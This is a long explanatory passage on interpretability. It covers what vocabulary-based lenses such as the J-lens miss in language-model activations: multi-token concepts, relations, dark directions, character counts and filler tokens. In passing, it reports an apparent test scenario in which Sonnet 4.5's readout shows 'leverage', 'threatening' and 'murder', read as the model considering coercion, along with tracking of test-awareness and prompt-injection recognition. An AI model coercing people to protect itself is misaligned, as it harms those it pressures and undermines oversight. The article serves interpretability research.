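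In real models, almost every direction overlaps with some token vectors, and a concept without its own token overlaps slightly with many of them. Suppose such a concept has a cosine of 0.1 with each of 50 mutually orthogonal token vectors. Together they account for 50 × 0.1² = 0.5, or half of its squared length, which is more than "black" and "hole" did in the first example. But any unrelated token with a score of 0.15 would rank above all 50, and 25 such tokens would keep all 50 off a top-25 list.

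This half of the concept is still recoverable in principle, since adding up the right 50 token vectors would give a vector with a cosine of 0.71 with the concept. But nobody knows in advance which 50 to add. The right tokens are even harder to spot if the same half is spread over 200 of them, because each then has a cosine of only 0.05 with the concept. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, the best of 100,000 randomly placed token vectors would reach about 0.07 by chance.

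Gurnee and colleagues use a statistic called lens-kurtosis, written κ, to measure how sharply a direction's readout peaks. They pass the direction through the J-lens to get a score s_i for each token i, and calculate the excess kurtosis of these scores:

κ = average of ((s_i − s̄) / σ)⁴ − 3

Here s̄ is the mean score and σ the standard deviation. The fourth power gives the most weight to extreme scores, and subtracting 3 makes κ zero for a normal distribution. Suppose 100,000 tokens have normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1/64, roughly what chance would produce in 4,096 dimensions. If half of a concept's squared length lies along one token's direction, that token scores 0.71 and κ rises to about 40. If that half is spread over 50 tokens instead, κ is only about 0.7.

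Gurnee and colleagues calculated κ for the directions that sparse autoencoders find. A feature for numerical limits has a κ of 20.9, higher than about 99.9% of features, and its top tokens are forms of one word, including "limits", "Limit" and the accented "lím". Most features have a low κ, but many of these track punctuation or document layout, so a low κ alone doesn't show that a concept is spread across many tokens. A high κ doesn't show that a feature represents an idea, because features that make the model immediately write a particular word also have one. Gong and colleagues applied kurtosis to whole readouts and found a spike in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, before the model had formed any lasting intermediate content. They warn that such peaks can come from the token the model has just read or from the uneven geometry of the vocabulary. A multi-token concept could also have a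 high κ if its first fragment scores strongly, so the statistic detects when a concept is spread across many tokens but not when the list shows only part of its name.

Gurnee and colleagues suspect that some abstract concepts spread across many tokens in this way even though the model represents each concept as a single direction. They have not measured how common this is. The idea that a situation is only a test takes many tokens to cover, whether or not the model represents it as a single direction. To capture it in the email scenario, they had to pick out 28 tokens that appeared near the top of the J-lens's lists at various points, including "fake", "scenario" and "mock", as well as fragments such as "hypoth" and "artific".

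They did measure a related effect, in which a category can appear in the readout as many of its members. They gave the model lists of 80 words and applied the J-lens at each comma, counting a word as present if it reached the top 25 in any workspace layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words read so far were present at a time, and only one or two within a single layer. These numbers didn't grow as the list went on. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were present after the first few, including words the model had not read yet. After just "shark", the readout contained "whale", "submarine" and "ocean".

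The model cannot have been remembering words it had not seen. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that it was representing the shared category, and that the lens displayed this single category as dozens of entries. Their conclusion is supported by what happened when a colour word followed eight animals. That one word cleared most of the animals from the readout, which looks more like one category replacing another than many separate items dropping out. Some of the effect may be ordinary prediction, since the J-lens picks up words the model is likely to write soon and any animal could come next in a list of animals, but prediction does not explain "submarine" as easily.

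"Animal" is a common word that very likely has its own token, so a missing name is probably not the cause here. Even a concept with a name can therefore show up mainly through related words. When Gurnee and colleagues had another model use J-lens readouts to investigate transcripts, they told it to look for "the family, not one exact term". That advice works for a family like sharks and whales, but it would not help with a concept spread over 50 tokens that have no obvious connection.

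### Missing relations

For a question about a spider's legs, the token list might contain "spider", "legs" and "eight". The list shows that the three concepts are present, but not that the legs belong to the spider or that there are eight of them. In cognitive science, the binding problem is the question of how a mind or machine links such concepts.

A larger vocabulary would not solve this problem, because the J-space component of an activation is a weighted sum of token vectors, and a sum has no order or grouping. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" could contribute the same three vectors with the same weights. The lack of grouping also makes it harder to reassemble a concept from its fragments. The entries that Opus 4.5 produced for the forged search results fit "prompt injection", but they would also fit "false prompt" or "poison injection", so a reader can tell which pair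 is meant only by already knowing the term.

A token list is harder to interpret when it mixes words from more than one concept. Gurnee and colleagues instructed Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits and farm animals while it copied an unrelated sentence. At one token, the readout alternated between fruit words and animal words. Those are easy to sort into two groups, but words from two plans involving the same people would be much harder to separate. Just before Sonnet 4.5 starts its reply in the email scenario, the list includes "leverage", "threatening" and "murder". Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model considering coercion, but the words alone could also reflect the model recognising a threat to itself.

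Comparing layers can recover some of the missing structure. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, "21" reaches the top of Opus 4.5's readout first, "42" follows about eight layers later, and "49" reaches the top only in the final layers. This shows the order of the steps, but a reader needs the prompt to see that 42 comes from doubling 21. Gurnee and colleagues think it plausible that models also mark relations and roles inside the activation, in a form that the J-lens doesn't read. They leave the search for such markers to future work.

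### How the tokenizer decides what is lost

The tokenizer, which developers fix before they train the model, determines which concepts can appear by name in the list. Tokenizers keep only common strings whole, so a lens can show "France" but shows only "tch" for Tchaikovsky, whatever the model has learned about each.

The same concept can also take more tokens in one model than in another. In the sentences Gong and colleagues used, Gemma-3-12B's tokenizer splits 81% of the concepts into two tokens and the rest into three or four. The Llama-3.1-8B tokenizer, whose vocabulary is about half as large, splits 72% into two. They chose only concepts with at least two tokens in every model, so these figures don't show how many concepts a larger vocabulary would turn into single tokens.

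A larger vocabulary helps less with phrases than with single words. About 37% of their sentences depend on a single written word, such as "blackmail", and a larger vocabulary could include more of these words. The other 63% depend on phrases of two to four words. Most tokenizers don't build tokens that run across a space, so "black hole" has at least two tokens however large the vocabulary is. Chinese is written without spaces between words, and Qwen's vocabulary contains some whole Chinese phrases, including one for "what does this mean".

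Whether a number can appear as a single entry depends on the tokenizer. Some tokenizers have tokens for two-digit numbers, apparently including Claude's, since "21" and "42" appear as entries. Many others split every number into digits. Nanda, in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, uses this to argue that a one-to-one match between concepts and tokens is "highly unlikely". A model that works out twenty-two as an intermediate result probably has a direction for that number, even if its tokenizer splits it into "2" and "2". A ranking lists each token once, so a lens on such a model would show the same entry "2" for 2, 22 and 222, unless the number also appeared as a word.

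Languages differ even more in how many of their words have their own tokens. Qwen3's tokenizer breaks Odia into so many pieces that few Odia words can have one. A concept can still be readable if the model also represents it in English. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the English word "big" appeared in the readout. The model used this English representation to answer, since swapping the vectors for "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer" changed the Chinese answer to the word for "long".

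Nanda is more cautious about how often the model works in English. Rows of W_U for English tokens may be slightly longer than others because English words are more common. Longer rows produce more extreme scores, so English words could be overrepresented in a top-ten list for that reason alone. In any case, working in English helps a token list show a concept only if English can name it in one token. An Odia concept without such a name would appear at best as fragments or related words.

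### Whether missing names explain failed swaps

Missing tokens could also explain some of the swaps that do not change the model's answer. Gurnee and colleagues expect this, but they have not shown it. Their evidence is an experiment with countries, months, animals and number words. For each category, they wrote four kinds of question, such as asking for a country's capital or language, and swapped one member of the category for another inside the activation. The answer changed to match the swap in 42 of 48 trials with countries and in none of 48 with number words. Across all four categories, swaps worked in 76 of 192 trials.

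Swaps mostly failed when the concept's token vector had little overlap with the activation before the swap. Countries overlapped most and number words least. The cause of the low overlap is unknown. Perhaps the model represents a small number along a direction that doesn't match the token vector for its name. Or it might calculate with small numbers outside the workspace, in which case a better vector wouldn't make the swap work. Missing names cannot explain the failures, because the number words in this test had their own tokens on the list.

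Nanda points to another source of error, which affects even concepts with good names. Averaging Jacobians over ordinary text is a crude method that gives only a noisy estimate of the direction the model uses. Noise does little harm when a person reads the list, because the right token only has to outrank the others. In an intervention, a noisy vector removes only part of the old concept and adds an error along with the new one. The results fit this account fairly well. After most failed swaps, the model still gave its original answer, and the answer for the new concept was often further down its list of predictions. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes from 76 to 101.

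Another finding could support either explanation. In the early workspace layers, the model's next feed-forward block amplified the SAE features with the highest lens-kurtosis more than it amplified the token vectors. Gurnee and colleagues take this as a sign that these features are closer to the directions the model works with, since token vectors can only represent single tokens, but noisy token vectors would produce the same difference.

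Gurnee and colleagues are similarly unsure what to make of positions in the workspace layers where the top tokens have no recognisable connection to the text. These tokens could be noise from the averaging, or they could reflect concepts that have no single-token name or meaningful content that nobody has managed to interpret. The researchers have not counted how often such positions occur.

For number words, a fairly simple experiment could distinguish between the explanations. Researchers could estimate a direction for each number by averaging activations over many prompts that imply the number without stating it, then swap those directions instead of the token vectors. If the answers changed to match, the token vectors were the problem. If the answers stayed the same, it would be more likely that the model handles small numbers outside the workspace.

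## Content that has no word

A list of tokens can lack a name for something in an activation for two reasons. The vocabulary may have no token for it, as with the signals a model uses to adjust its confidence. The token may also exist but be inactive, as "past" often is while a model continues a story in the past tense. The list looks the same in both cases, so distinguishing them requires other evidence.

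### How a direction drops out of the readout

Let v be a direction in the activations at layer ℓ. Apart from the rescaling, moving an activation one unit along v changes the J-lens score of token q by

Δs_q = w_q · (J_ℓ v)

where w_q is the token's row in W_U. This change is close to zero for every token if J_ℓ shrinks v to almost nothing, or if J_ℓ v points in a direction to which W_U barely responds. For the logit lens, only the response of W_U matters.

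A singular value decomposition measures that response by dividing the activation space into perpendicular directions, each with a gain, the factor by which W_U stretches a vector along it. The gains are very uneven. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) reports that the largest gain in Google's Gemma-2-2B is about 410, the second 107 and the twentieth about 32. A component along the top direction therefore affects the scores about 13 times as much as an equally long component along the twentieth.

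Cancedda (2024), in *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, studied the 5% of directions with the lowest gain in the Llama 2 models and called them "dark". In the 13-billion-parameter model, these are 256 of 5,120 directions. Cancedda's initial idea was that models might use them to keep track of long-range information without disturbing the next prediction. If so, the dark directions could hold a lot of content that a lens misses.

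Their main function turned out to be more mundane. An attention head has to distribute a fixed total of attention over the tokens so far. When none of them is relevant, it puts most of its attention on the marker that begins the text, which researchers call an attention sink. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the feed-forward block in layer 3 adds a very long and almost entirely dark vector at this marker, so heads can attend to it with little effect on the prediction.

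Removing the dark directions often made the model repeat itself. But when Cancedda swapped the dark components of every token except the first with those from unrelated texts, prediction error no longer rose sharply. This is evidence that the dark directions hold little important information about particular texts, at least in Llama 2. Some later tokens that attract a lot of attention also have large dark components, and Cancedda could not establish what these do.

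Low-gain directions also help a model adjust its confidence. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) measured how much of each neuron's output vector lies in the low-gain directions of W_U. In GPT-2 Small and in the last layer of Llama 2 7B, a distinct group of neurons writes mostly into these directions. Through the final rescaling, these "entropy neurons" affect how widely the model spreads its probabilities.

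Suppose an activation has length 3 along directions that affect the scores, and an entropy neuron adds a dark component of length 4 at right angles to it, making the total length 5. Rescaling the activation to a standard length then shrinks every score to three fifths of what it would have been without the dark component. If only two tokens matter and their scores would have been 2 points apart, the probability of the more likely one falls from 88% to 77%, but the ranking stays the same.

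*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that disabling the three strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 Medium reduced the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how spread out they are, by over 3%, but changed the prediction error by only 0.1%. Disabling them had no effect in a version of the model without the rescaling step. Confidence is therefore a clear case of content that the model uses but that no entry in a ranking can show.

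### Effects that cancel in the average

The J-lens can also miss a direction that has a strong effect on the output, if that effect varies. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, split the length of J_ℓ v, for a direction v of length 1, into three factors:

‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

The magnitude a(v) is the average size of the effect of a nudge along v, measured separately for each context and each distance between tokens. The lag coherence ρ_τ is the fraction of this magnitude that remains after averaging the effects over distances. The context coherence ρ_c is the fraction of that remaining magnitude that is left after also averaging over contexts. Both coherences lie between 0 and 1.

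For example, suppose a nudge raises the score of "past" by 1 in 60% of contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other 40%. The average effect is only 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the effect instead changes sign from each token to the next, averaging over distances reduces it to almost nothing. The J-lens therefore detects information that stays the same for a while, such as a document's topic, better than information that changes with every word, such as the part of speech.

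Ostrow and colleagues tested this on a two-layer transformer trained on artificial sequences. Each sequence depended on three hidden states that moved around a ring of eight positions. One state stayed in place by default, another moved two positions per token, and the last moved four, to the opposite side of the ring. The J-lens should respond most to the stationary state and least to the one that moves four positions. It did in every training run at the first layer and in all but one at the second.

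In four open language models, the strongest directions of the averaged Jacobian also had more consistent effects than random directions. But this analysis covers the whole matrix, while the J-space consists of sparse combinations of token vectors, and each token vector mixes many of the matrix's directions. Ostrow and colleagues also used only one dataset, one layer per model and one range of distances.

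The theory suggests a way to recover some of the cancelled information. If τ is the distance between the two tokens, the average can give each distance its own weight:

J_ℓ^ω = average of e^(−iωτ) ∂h_(final, t+τ) / ∂h_(ℓ, t)

With ω = 0, all weights are 1 and the result is an ordinary J-lens. With ω = π, the weights alternate between −1 and +1, so an effect that changes sign at every token adds up instead of cancelling. On the artificial task, changing ω picked out the hidden state that moved at the matching speed. Ostrow and colleagues suggest using these lenses to look for syntax, but have not yet shown that this works in a real language model. The output would still be a list of tokens, so the method helps with fast-changing content only if it has a name.

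### What lies outside the J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that the J-space never explains more than 10% of the variance of the activations, beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. The same work contains evidence that the rest is not all content without words. Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for concepts that have their own tokens. They recorded the activation just before the model answered a request to talk about the concept, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The J-space component made up only 6% to 7% of the variance of these vectors, so most of the vector lies outside the J-space even when the concept has its own token.

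Variance is also a poor guide for a mathematical reason. Ostrow and colleagues prove that a direction the averaging favours can explain an arbitrarily large or small share of the variance. For example, suppose activations vary with a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another, so the first accounts for 99% of the variance. If J_ℓ multiplies the first by 0.01 and the second by 5, their typical contributions to the lens are 0.1 and 5, and the readout depends almost entirely on the second.

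SAE features give a better idea of what the rest contains. Gurnee and colleagues calculated the lens-kurtosis κ for a million features from layer 50 of the model. κ measures how sharply a direction's readout peaks on a few tokens. Among the features with low values, one responds to the loop variable in code that counts down (κ = 0.3), another to section headers in academic papers written in Markdown (κ = 0.3), and a third to the first digit of a page range in a citation (κ = 0.5). The top J-lens tokens for all three are unrelated to what the features respond to.

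To count the features that belong in the J-space, they set a threshold for κ and excluded features that mainly make the model write a particular word next. They excluded a feature on this second ground if, in more than 10% of its strongest activations, the next token was among the feature's ten highest-scoring tokens. The share of features that passed both tests was highest in the workspace layers, at about 15%. Features in the J-space tended to activate more strongly than others, but in the later workspace layers they activated less often.

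The 85% figure doesn't measure how much of what the model represents has no word. Some of the features that failed are probably concepts spread over many tokens, and others failed because they predict a word. The count also depends on how the SAE divides the activations, and a single feature may combine parts inside and outside the J-space.

Even the features for loop variables and page ranges can be described in phrases, but a model rarely needs to write those phrases, unlike the word "blackmail". When a number begins a page range, the model has to represent that fact to write the dash and larger number that follow, but it doesn't have to write "page range". Even if a larger vocabulary included a name for such a feature, a lens built from what the model tends to write could still give that name a low score.

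### Names that appear only on request

Tense, dialect and part of speech have common one-word names. To find out when those names appear in the readout, Gurnee and colleagues showed the model the same short passage after two different questions. They asked it either for the next word, which it could get right only by respecting some property of the text, or for the name of that property. Since the passage was identical, any difference in the J-lens readouts had to come from the question.

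In one passage, the next word had to be an adjective. When asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the readouts. When asked for the part of speech, it answered correctly, and words for adjectives appeared in the readouts at three positions in the passage. For a passage set in the past, "past" appeared when the model was asked when the events took place, but never when it only had to continue the text.

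The same pattern appeared with dialect, register, grammatical number and tone. For example, the model continued a passage in British spelling with "colour", but the name of the dialect was mostly or entirely missing from the readouts. These are illustrations rather than a large sample, but they show that a model can use a property without its name becoming active.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether the name and the property can change separately. They gave the model some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was written in Python. They did the same with tense, part of speech and capital letters, using 24 texts for each. They measured how active the property's name was in the J-lens, and used a linear probe to measure how strongly the property itself was present. They built the probe from the difference between average activations on texts with and without the property, then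 removed the probe's J-space component.

Telling the model to imagine a property typically raised the property's name in the J-lens by several standard deviations, but moved the probe by no more than about one. Text that really had the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations. For some properties, the name stayed inactive even in such text. For example, a past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations while "past" remained far down the J-lens list.

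The second result matters more here because it shows that a strong representation of tense can exist without an active name. The instruction may have failed to move the probe for a less interesting reason. Python and JavaScript use different characters, and many English verbs have a distinctive past-tense ending. If the probe partly responds to these surface features, its output could not change much while the text stayed the same, even if the model followed the instruction.

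Asking the model about a property is a practical way to tell whether the word for it is inactive or missing. If the name then appears in the list, the vocabulary has a word for the property. But the question also changes what the model computes, so the name may come from an additional step rather than having been present but inactive. If no name appears, the content may lack a word, or the model may be unable to report it. For example, a model has no obvious way to report the dark vector at its attention sink, even though researchers have a name for it.

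### Character counts

A model that continues text with a fixed line width has to track roughly how many characters the current line contains. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model eleven such passages. When it only had to continue the text, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the J-lens showed essentially no numbers, and changing the numbers in the J-space did not move the line break. When they asked for the line length of one passage, the model output "46", and numbers appeared in the J-lens at 20 positions. Numbers appeared at even more positions when they asked for the first letter of the count, although the model then had to output "F" and never output a number.

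The count therefore has a word, which becomes active when the model needs to report the count or use it in a further step. That word is often only approximately right. When the model was told to count characters silently, its readout after a 40-character line included "forty", but also "39", "41", "43", "thirty" and "fifty". On Claude Opus 4.5, between 14% and 56% of the top-ranked numbers matched the true width, depending on how the instruction was worded.

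The model's representation of the count is harder to match to a token. An earlier Anthropic paper, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), found that character counts lie along a curve in the space of activations. The curve is a one-dimensional manifold, meaning that the count alone specifies each point on it, even though the curve bends through several dimensions.

The bend has a practical use. If the counts lay along a straight line, the score of any fixed direction would either rise steadily with the count, fall steadily or stay the same. No direction could respond most strongly to 46 and less strongly to both 45 and 47. On a circle, this is possible. Suppose the model represents a count by an angle θ, as the point (cos θ, sin θ). The direction at angle φ then gives it the score

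cos φ cos θ + sin φ sin θ = cos(θ − φ)

This score is highest when θ = φ, so each count has a direction that responds to it most. Neighbouring counts still score almost the same. If successive counts are 5 degrees apart, the next count scores 0.996 instead of 1. A model can separate them better by adding dimensions in which the curve bends more quickly. Adding a second circle, with 20 degrees between successive counts and equal weight on both circles, lowers the similarity between neighbours to about 0.97.

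A vocabulary readout shows this curve only where it overlaps with token vectors. If the curve overlaps with none of them, the model can keep a precise count without any number appearing in the list. Even if every number had a token vector, the readout would show only separate points, without revealing that they form a curve or that the model can move along it as it reads more characters. An SAE has a related problem, because it can only approximate the curve with several features that are each active over part of it.

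### Images and filler tokens

A readout can contain words even when the input has none. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a face drawn with punctuation marks and, in another prompt, the amino acid sequence of a fluorescent protein. The J-lens showed that the model had recognised the face and identified the protein's function, while the logit lens produced mostly noise. For the protein, the tuned lens only predicted the next letter of the sequence.

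In vision-language models, a separate network turns patches of an image into vectors, which the language model processes alongside the vectors for text. Researchers can also apply a lens at the image positions. If a patch shows a dog, the lens's readout can include "dog", but the dog's exact outline, its position and the shade of its fur would take many words to describe or have no exact description. *iLens* (2026) presents a method for decoding and editing activations in language models and vision-language models, and its tests include the logit lens and the J-lens.

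Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the J-space may be so verbal because current language models can act only by writing tokens. They predict that models which also generate images could develop a visual component in their workspace. A lens based only on text tokens would then miss more of what the workspace contains.

Filler tokens are the opposite case, in which the visible text is meaningless but the activations contain content that words can name. A filler is a sequence such as a row of dots or "1 2 3 4 5" that researchers place between a question and its answer. Because the model processes every token, the filler gives it more positions at which to compute. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested this on the open models DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy on a system of equations rose from 31% to 61%, and Kimi K2's from 18% to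 36%. The gains were smaller on most other tasks, and filler placed before the question did not help.

One task was to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. In DeepSeek V3, the logit lens showed the first number mainly at the early filler tokens and the second at later ones. When the model answered correctly, the sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were still present but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them. A J-lens found each number at the same layer and position as the logit lens did, and its accuracy was within two percentage points of the logit lens's.

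To check whether the model used this content, Brauer and colleagues copied the stored attention data at the filler tokens from one question into another. With 100 dots and a task that used only one fact, the answer to the first question rose from about 96th place to 11th in the model's predictions, and the model gave this answer 13% of the time.

They also built an automatic decoder. It applies the logit lens at every layer and filler position, subtracts the average readout over many examples to remove formatting noise, and adds up the remaining scores. Another language model then interprets the 50 highest-scoring tokens. The decoder recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and task. Without the interpreting model, the value was among the top two tokens 35% to 85% of the time. In control tests, they removed the true values from the list, and the results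 indicated that the interpreting model was mostly choosing among the listed tokens rather than solving the question itself.

A model's activations may therefore be readable even when the text is meaningless. But the intermediate steps in every task here were numbers, letters, cities or chemical elements, so the high recovery rates don't show how well the decoder would work on a calculation whose steps have no names.

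### Reading activations without a vocabulary

A linear probe is trained to detect one property, chosen in advance by a researcher, from examples with and without it. The property does not need its own token, so a probe can test for a grammatical state, a line length or the position of an object in an image. A probe cannot discover a property nobody thought to look for, and it may instead detect something that merely accompanies the chosen property in the training examples.

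A probe can detect a topic accurately and still work poorly for making a model write about it. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained probes for ten simple topics, including coffee, snow and yoga, on four models with up to about 8 billion parameters. Every probe classified the test examples with 100% accuracy. But getting the models to write about these topics took much larger changes to the activations with the probes than with the logit lens or the tuned lens. The researchers attribute this to accidental patterns in the training data.

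The comparison favoured the lenses because all ten topics were words or short names. Bhalla and colleagues could not use the logit lens at all to make a model write in French. A direction for the token "French" presumably makes a model more likely to write that word, which is different from writing in the language. So a property of a text can lack a useful token vector even when its name is in the vocabulary.

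Researchers can find SAE features without choosing a property in advance, then label them using the texts that activate them. Gurnee and colleagues used this method to identify features for loop variables and page ranges, even though the features' top J-lens tokens did not indicate what they represented. But the labels can be wrong. Bhalla and colleagues found that a feature labelled "references to coffee" sometimes stood for beans and coffee beans instead. A label also describes when a feature is active, not what the model does with it. And an SAE may have no feature for the content a researcher is looking for.

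In the same comparison, SAE directions were nearly perpendicular to lens directions, even where both made the model generate text about a topic. SAE directions were more similar to probe directions. Bhalla and colleagues speculate that SAEs and probes mostly capture the preceding text, while lenses capture what the model is about to generate. If so, the two kinds of method can give different results for the same activation and both be correct.

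An SAE feature has an encoder vector, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the reconstructed activation. Applying the logit lens to the decoder vector shows only the tokens that the feature promotes directly. *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) also looks for the tokens that activate the feature, and includes the feature's indirect effects through later parts of the model. This produced coherent sets of tokens for features that were uninterpretable with the logit lens.

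Some features that appear to have no word may therefore only lack a direct connection to the output. Lee and colleagues suggest that later parts of the model read features through subspaces specific to each layer, which would explain how a direction with little effect through W_U can still influence the output. However, Query Lens describes everything with tokens. It might connect a feature for page ranges to the surrounding digits and dashes, but a person would have to infer that these form a page range.

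Another approach, which needs no token or label, is to compare an activation with a large store of activations from known texts and read the passages that match most closely. If these passages cover different subjects but all stop about 46 characters into a line, the activation probably contains a character count. But two passages can match because of their topic, their grammar or a large component that has little to do with either, and the search doesn't show which of these the model uses. It also works only if the store contains suitable examples.

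Geometric analysis examines how activations change as a researcher varies the input step by step. This is how the curve for character counts can come to light, and it can also test conclusions that depend on a lens. To check whether the apparent start of the workspace at layer 38 is only a fault of the J-lens, Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of the input vectors for two countries, A and B:

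(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

The researchers increased α from 0 to 1 and measured where the activation lay on the line between its values for the two pure inputs. In the early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one end to the other. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one end and then switched abruptly to the other. This measurement detected a change at that depth without using the vocabulary. It does not identify what the model represents in the earlier layers, because the researchers had to choose the two end points.

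## Whether the missed content takes part in reasoning

A token list that misses only content like the character count a model uses to place a line break would still show most of what matters when the model reasons about facts, plans and people. If the list also misses steps of that reasoning, it gives an incomplete account of how the model reached its answer. Researchers have tested whether the missed content takes part in reasoning by altering the parts of an activation that a lens can express and the parts it cannot, then checking which changes affect the answer.

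### Two views of the J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a reason to expect word-like representations to have a special role. A language model can act only by producing tokens, so the results of its computation must eventually become words. If it stores intermediate results in a format close to the vocabulary, later layers can use them with little translation. Most of its input is also text, so the same format suits both input and output. On this view, the lens mainly misses routine processing. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic invited, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache similarly describe the evidence as showing that information used only by routine tasks stays out of the J-space unless a task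 explicitly calls for it.

On the other view, the J-space is a rough approximation to a larger working memory, whose contents need not match tokens. Nanda thinks a one-to-one match is highly unlikely. His argument for such a memory, which does not mention the vocabulary, is that a model has to store the 7 somewhere to work out (3 + 4) × 2 before writing anything. His best guess is that token vectors come close to the directions the model uses for this because one common use of a concept is to write its name. A concept that one part of the model produces for only one other part might not use a shared direction.

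Patrick Butlin of Eleos AI Research and three colleagues, writing in the same collection, call this hypothetical memory the W-space. It might have a single entry for a dog, even though the vocabulary has separate tokens for "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien". It might also have entries for a sheepdog, a dog that does something and a dog that something happens to, even if the vocabulary has no token for them.

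The two views overlap, since Gurnee and colleagues accept that the J-lens captures the workspace incompletely. But if a researcher alters content outside the J-space, reasoning should hardly change under the first view, while under the second it should change whenever that content includes a concept the vocabulary has no single token for.

### Splitting a concept into two parts

Gurnee and colleagues split each of their vectors for whole concepts into a small J-space part, made from 16 token vectors, and a much larger remainder. They asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and name it. Before it answered, they used only one of the two parts to swap the chosen item for another. The new item reached the model's top five predictions in 59% of trials when they swapped the J-space parts and in 5% when they swapped the remainders. Swapping pure token vectors succeeded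 in 88% of trials.

In a second experiment, the researchers added either the J-space part of a concept or the remainder to the model's activations on a prompt, then asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought. The model reported the J-space part nearly as often as a pure token vector, but it rarely reported the remainder, even at several times the strength.

The remainder's small effect could still depend on the J-space, if later layers detect the concept and write it back there. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiments while holding the relevant J-space coordinates at their values from an undisturbed run, at every layer and position. This reduced the remainder's effect to zero in the naming task and nearly to zero in the other.

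The J-space part therefore controls whether the model can name a concept. This is weaker evidence about reasoning, because the design favours words. The J-lens picks out directions by their effect on what the model writes, and the test also measures success by what the model writes. The clamp also makes a result of zero almost inevitable in the naming task. By the last layers, the token vector for "Rugby" nearly matches the row of W_U that sets the score of "Rugby", so clamping along that vector nearly fixes the score.

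The researchers also scaled all the changes to the same size. The J-space part accounts for only 6% to 7% of the variance, so it is naturally about a quarter as long as the remainder, and equal scaling makes it about four times stronger relative to the remainder. The result compares the effects of the two parts at equal length, so it doesn't show which has more effect in an ordinary activation.

A test on Meta's open model Llama-3.3-70B indicates that the remainder affects the model's output. In *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't*, Viswanath split vectors for concepts such as "secrecy" and "elephant" and injected the parts separately. The model never named a concept from its remainder, but a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in free text, identified the concept almost every time. The remainder also raised the log-probability of the concept's token by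 21 nats. This is about a billionfold increase in probability, so the token must have been extremely unlikely to begin with. The increase also doesn't show that the model reasons with the concept.

Viswanath also found that the model's ability to report a concept grew smoothly as the J-space part included more token vectors. The boundary between what is inside and outside J-space therefore depends partly on how many vectors a researcher allows.

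### Swaps in multi-step questions

Questions with an unstated intermediate step are a better test, because the model must use the concept without naming it. For each of 90 such questions, Gurnee and colleagues built a direction for the intermediate concept without using the J-lens. To get the direction for China, they averaged activations over prompts that implied China through different clues and asked different things about it, then subtracted the average for all the concepts. The J-space part of these directions, now made from 25 token vectors, explained about 10% to 15% of their variance.

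Swapping only the J-space part changed the answer to match in 61% of trials, about as often as swapping token vectors (60%). Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, or 6% with the clamp. The clamp is more informative here because it holds "China" in place rather than an answer like "Beijing", unless the answer is also among the clamped tokens. The drop from 28% to 6% suggests that most of the remainder's influence on the answer passes through the J-space. Still, swapping the remainder worked much more often than in the naming task, even though the matching answer now had to rank first rather than in the top five.

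Two further experiments make it harder to argue that token vectors matter only because the model has to answer in words. In one, the model had to choose between A and B after learning that its last choice, A, had made it happy or sad. The J-lens showed words like "repeat" or "switch", and swapping one plan for the other reversed the choice. The answer was a single letter, so the swap can't have worked by making the model write the name of the plan.

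In the other experiment, a sentence about croissants and the Louvre implied France, and the model had to name a country that the sentence was *not* describing. Across 63 such prompts, removing the implied concept's token vector from the early workspace layers made the model about five times as likely to name that concept by mistake. The model could still name the concept when asked to, even without the vector. If the vector only pushed the model towards writing "France", removing it should have made the mistake rarer.

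These results support a special role for word-like representations, but the concepts involved had their own tokens or were close to concepts that did. J-lens swaps mostly fail for longer names like Tchaikovsky. When Gurnee and colleagues used the Template Lens's whole-word directions instead, the swaps worked about as well for long names as for short ones. So the multi-token concepts that the J-lens misses do take part in reasoning, and the model seems to use "Tchaikovsky" in much the same way as "spider".

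Qwen's unusual vocabulary lets a lens show other concepts that most lenses would miss. Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia found that Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" and "this sentence" appear in Qwen 3.6 27B's J-lens readouts when a text is ambiguous, for instance after a line of verse that could have been prose. When they pushed the activations away from these tokens' vectors, the model less often recognised a pun, a rhyme or a hint that wordplay was wanted. The model normally explained the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but in one altered run it praised eggs as a healthy breakfast.

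Nanda suspects that other models have the same concepts but no tokens that would reveal them. The results are preliminary. The team used only six hand-picked prompts, and removing the vectors instead of pushing against them had little effect. Pushing hard can also damage a model's processing in general, although the team chose strengths at which the text stayed coherent.

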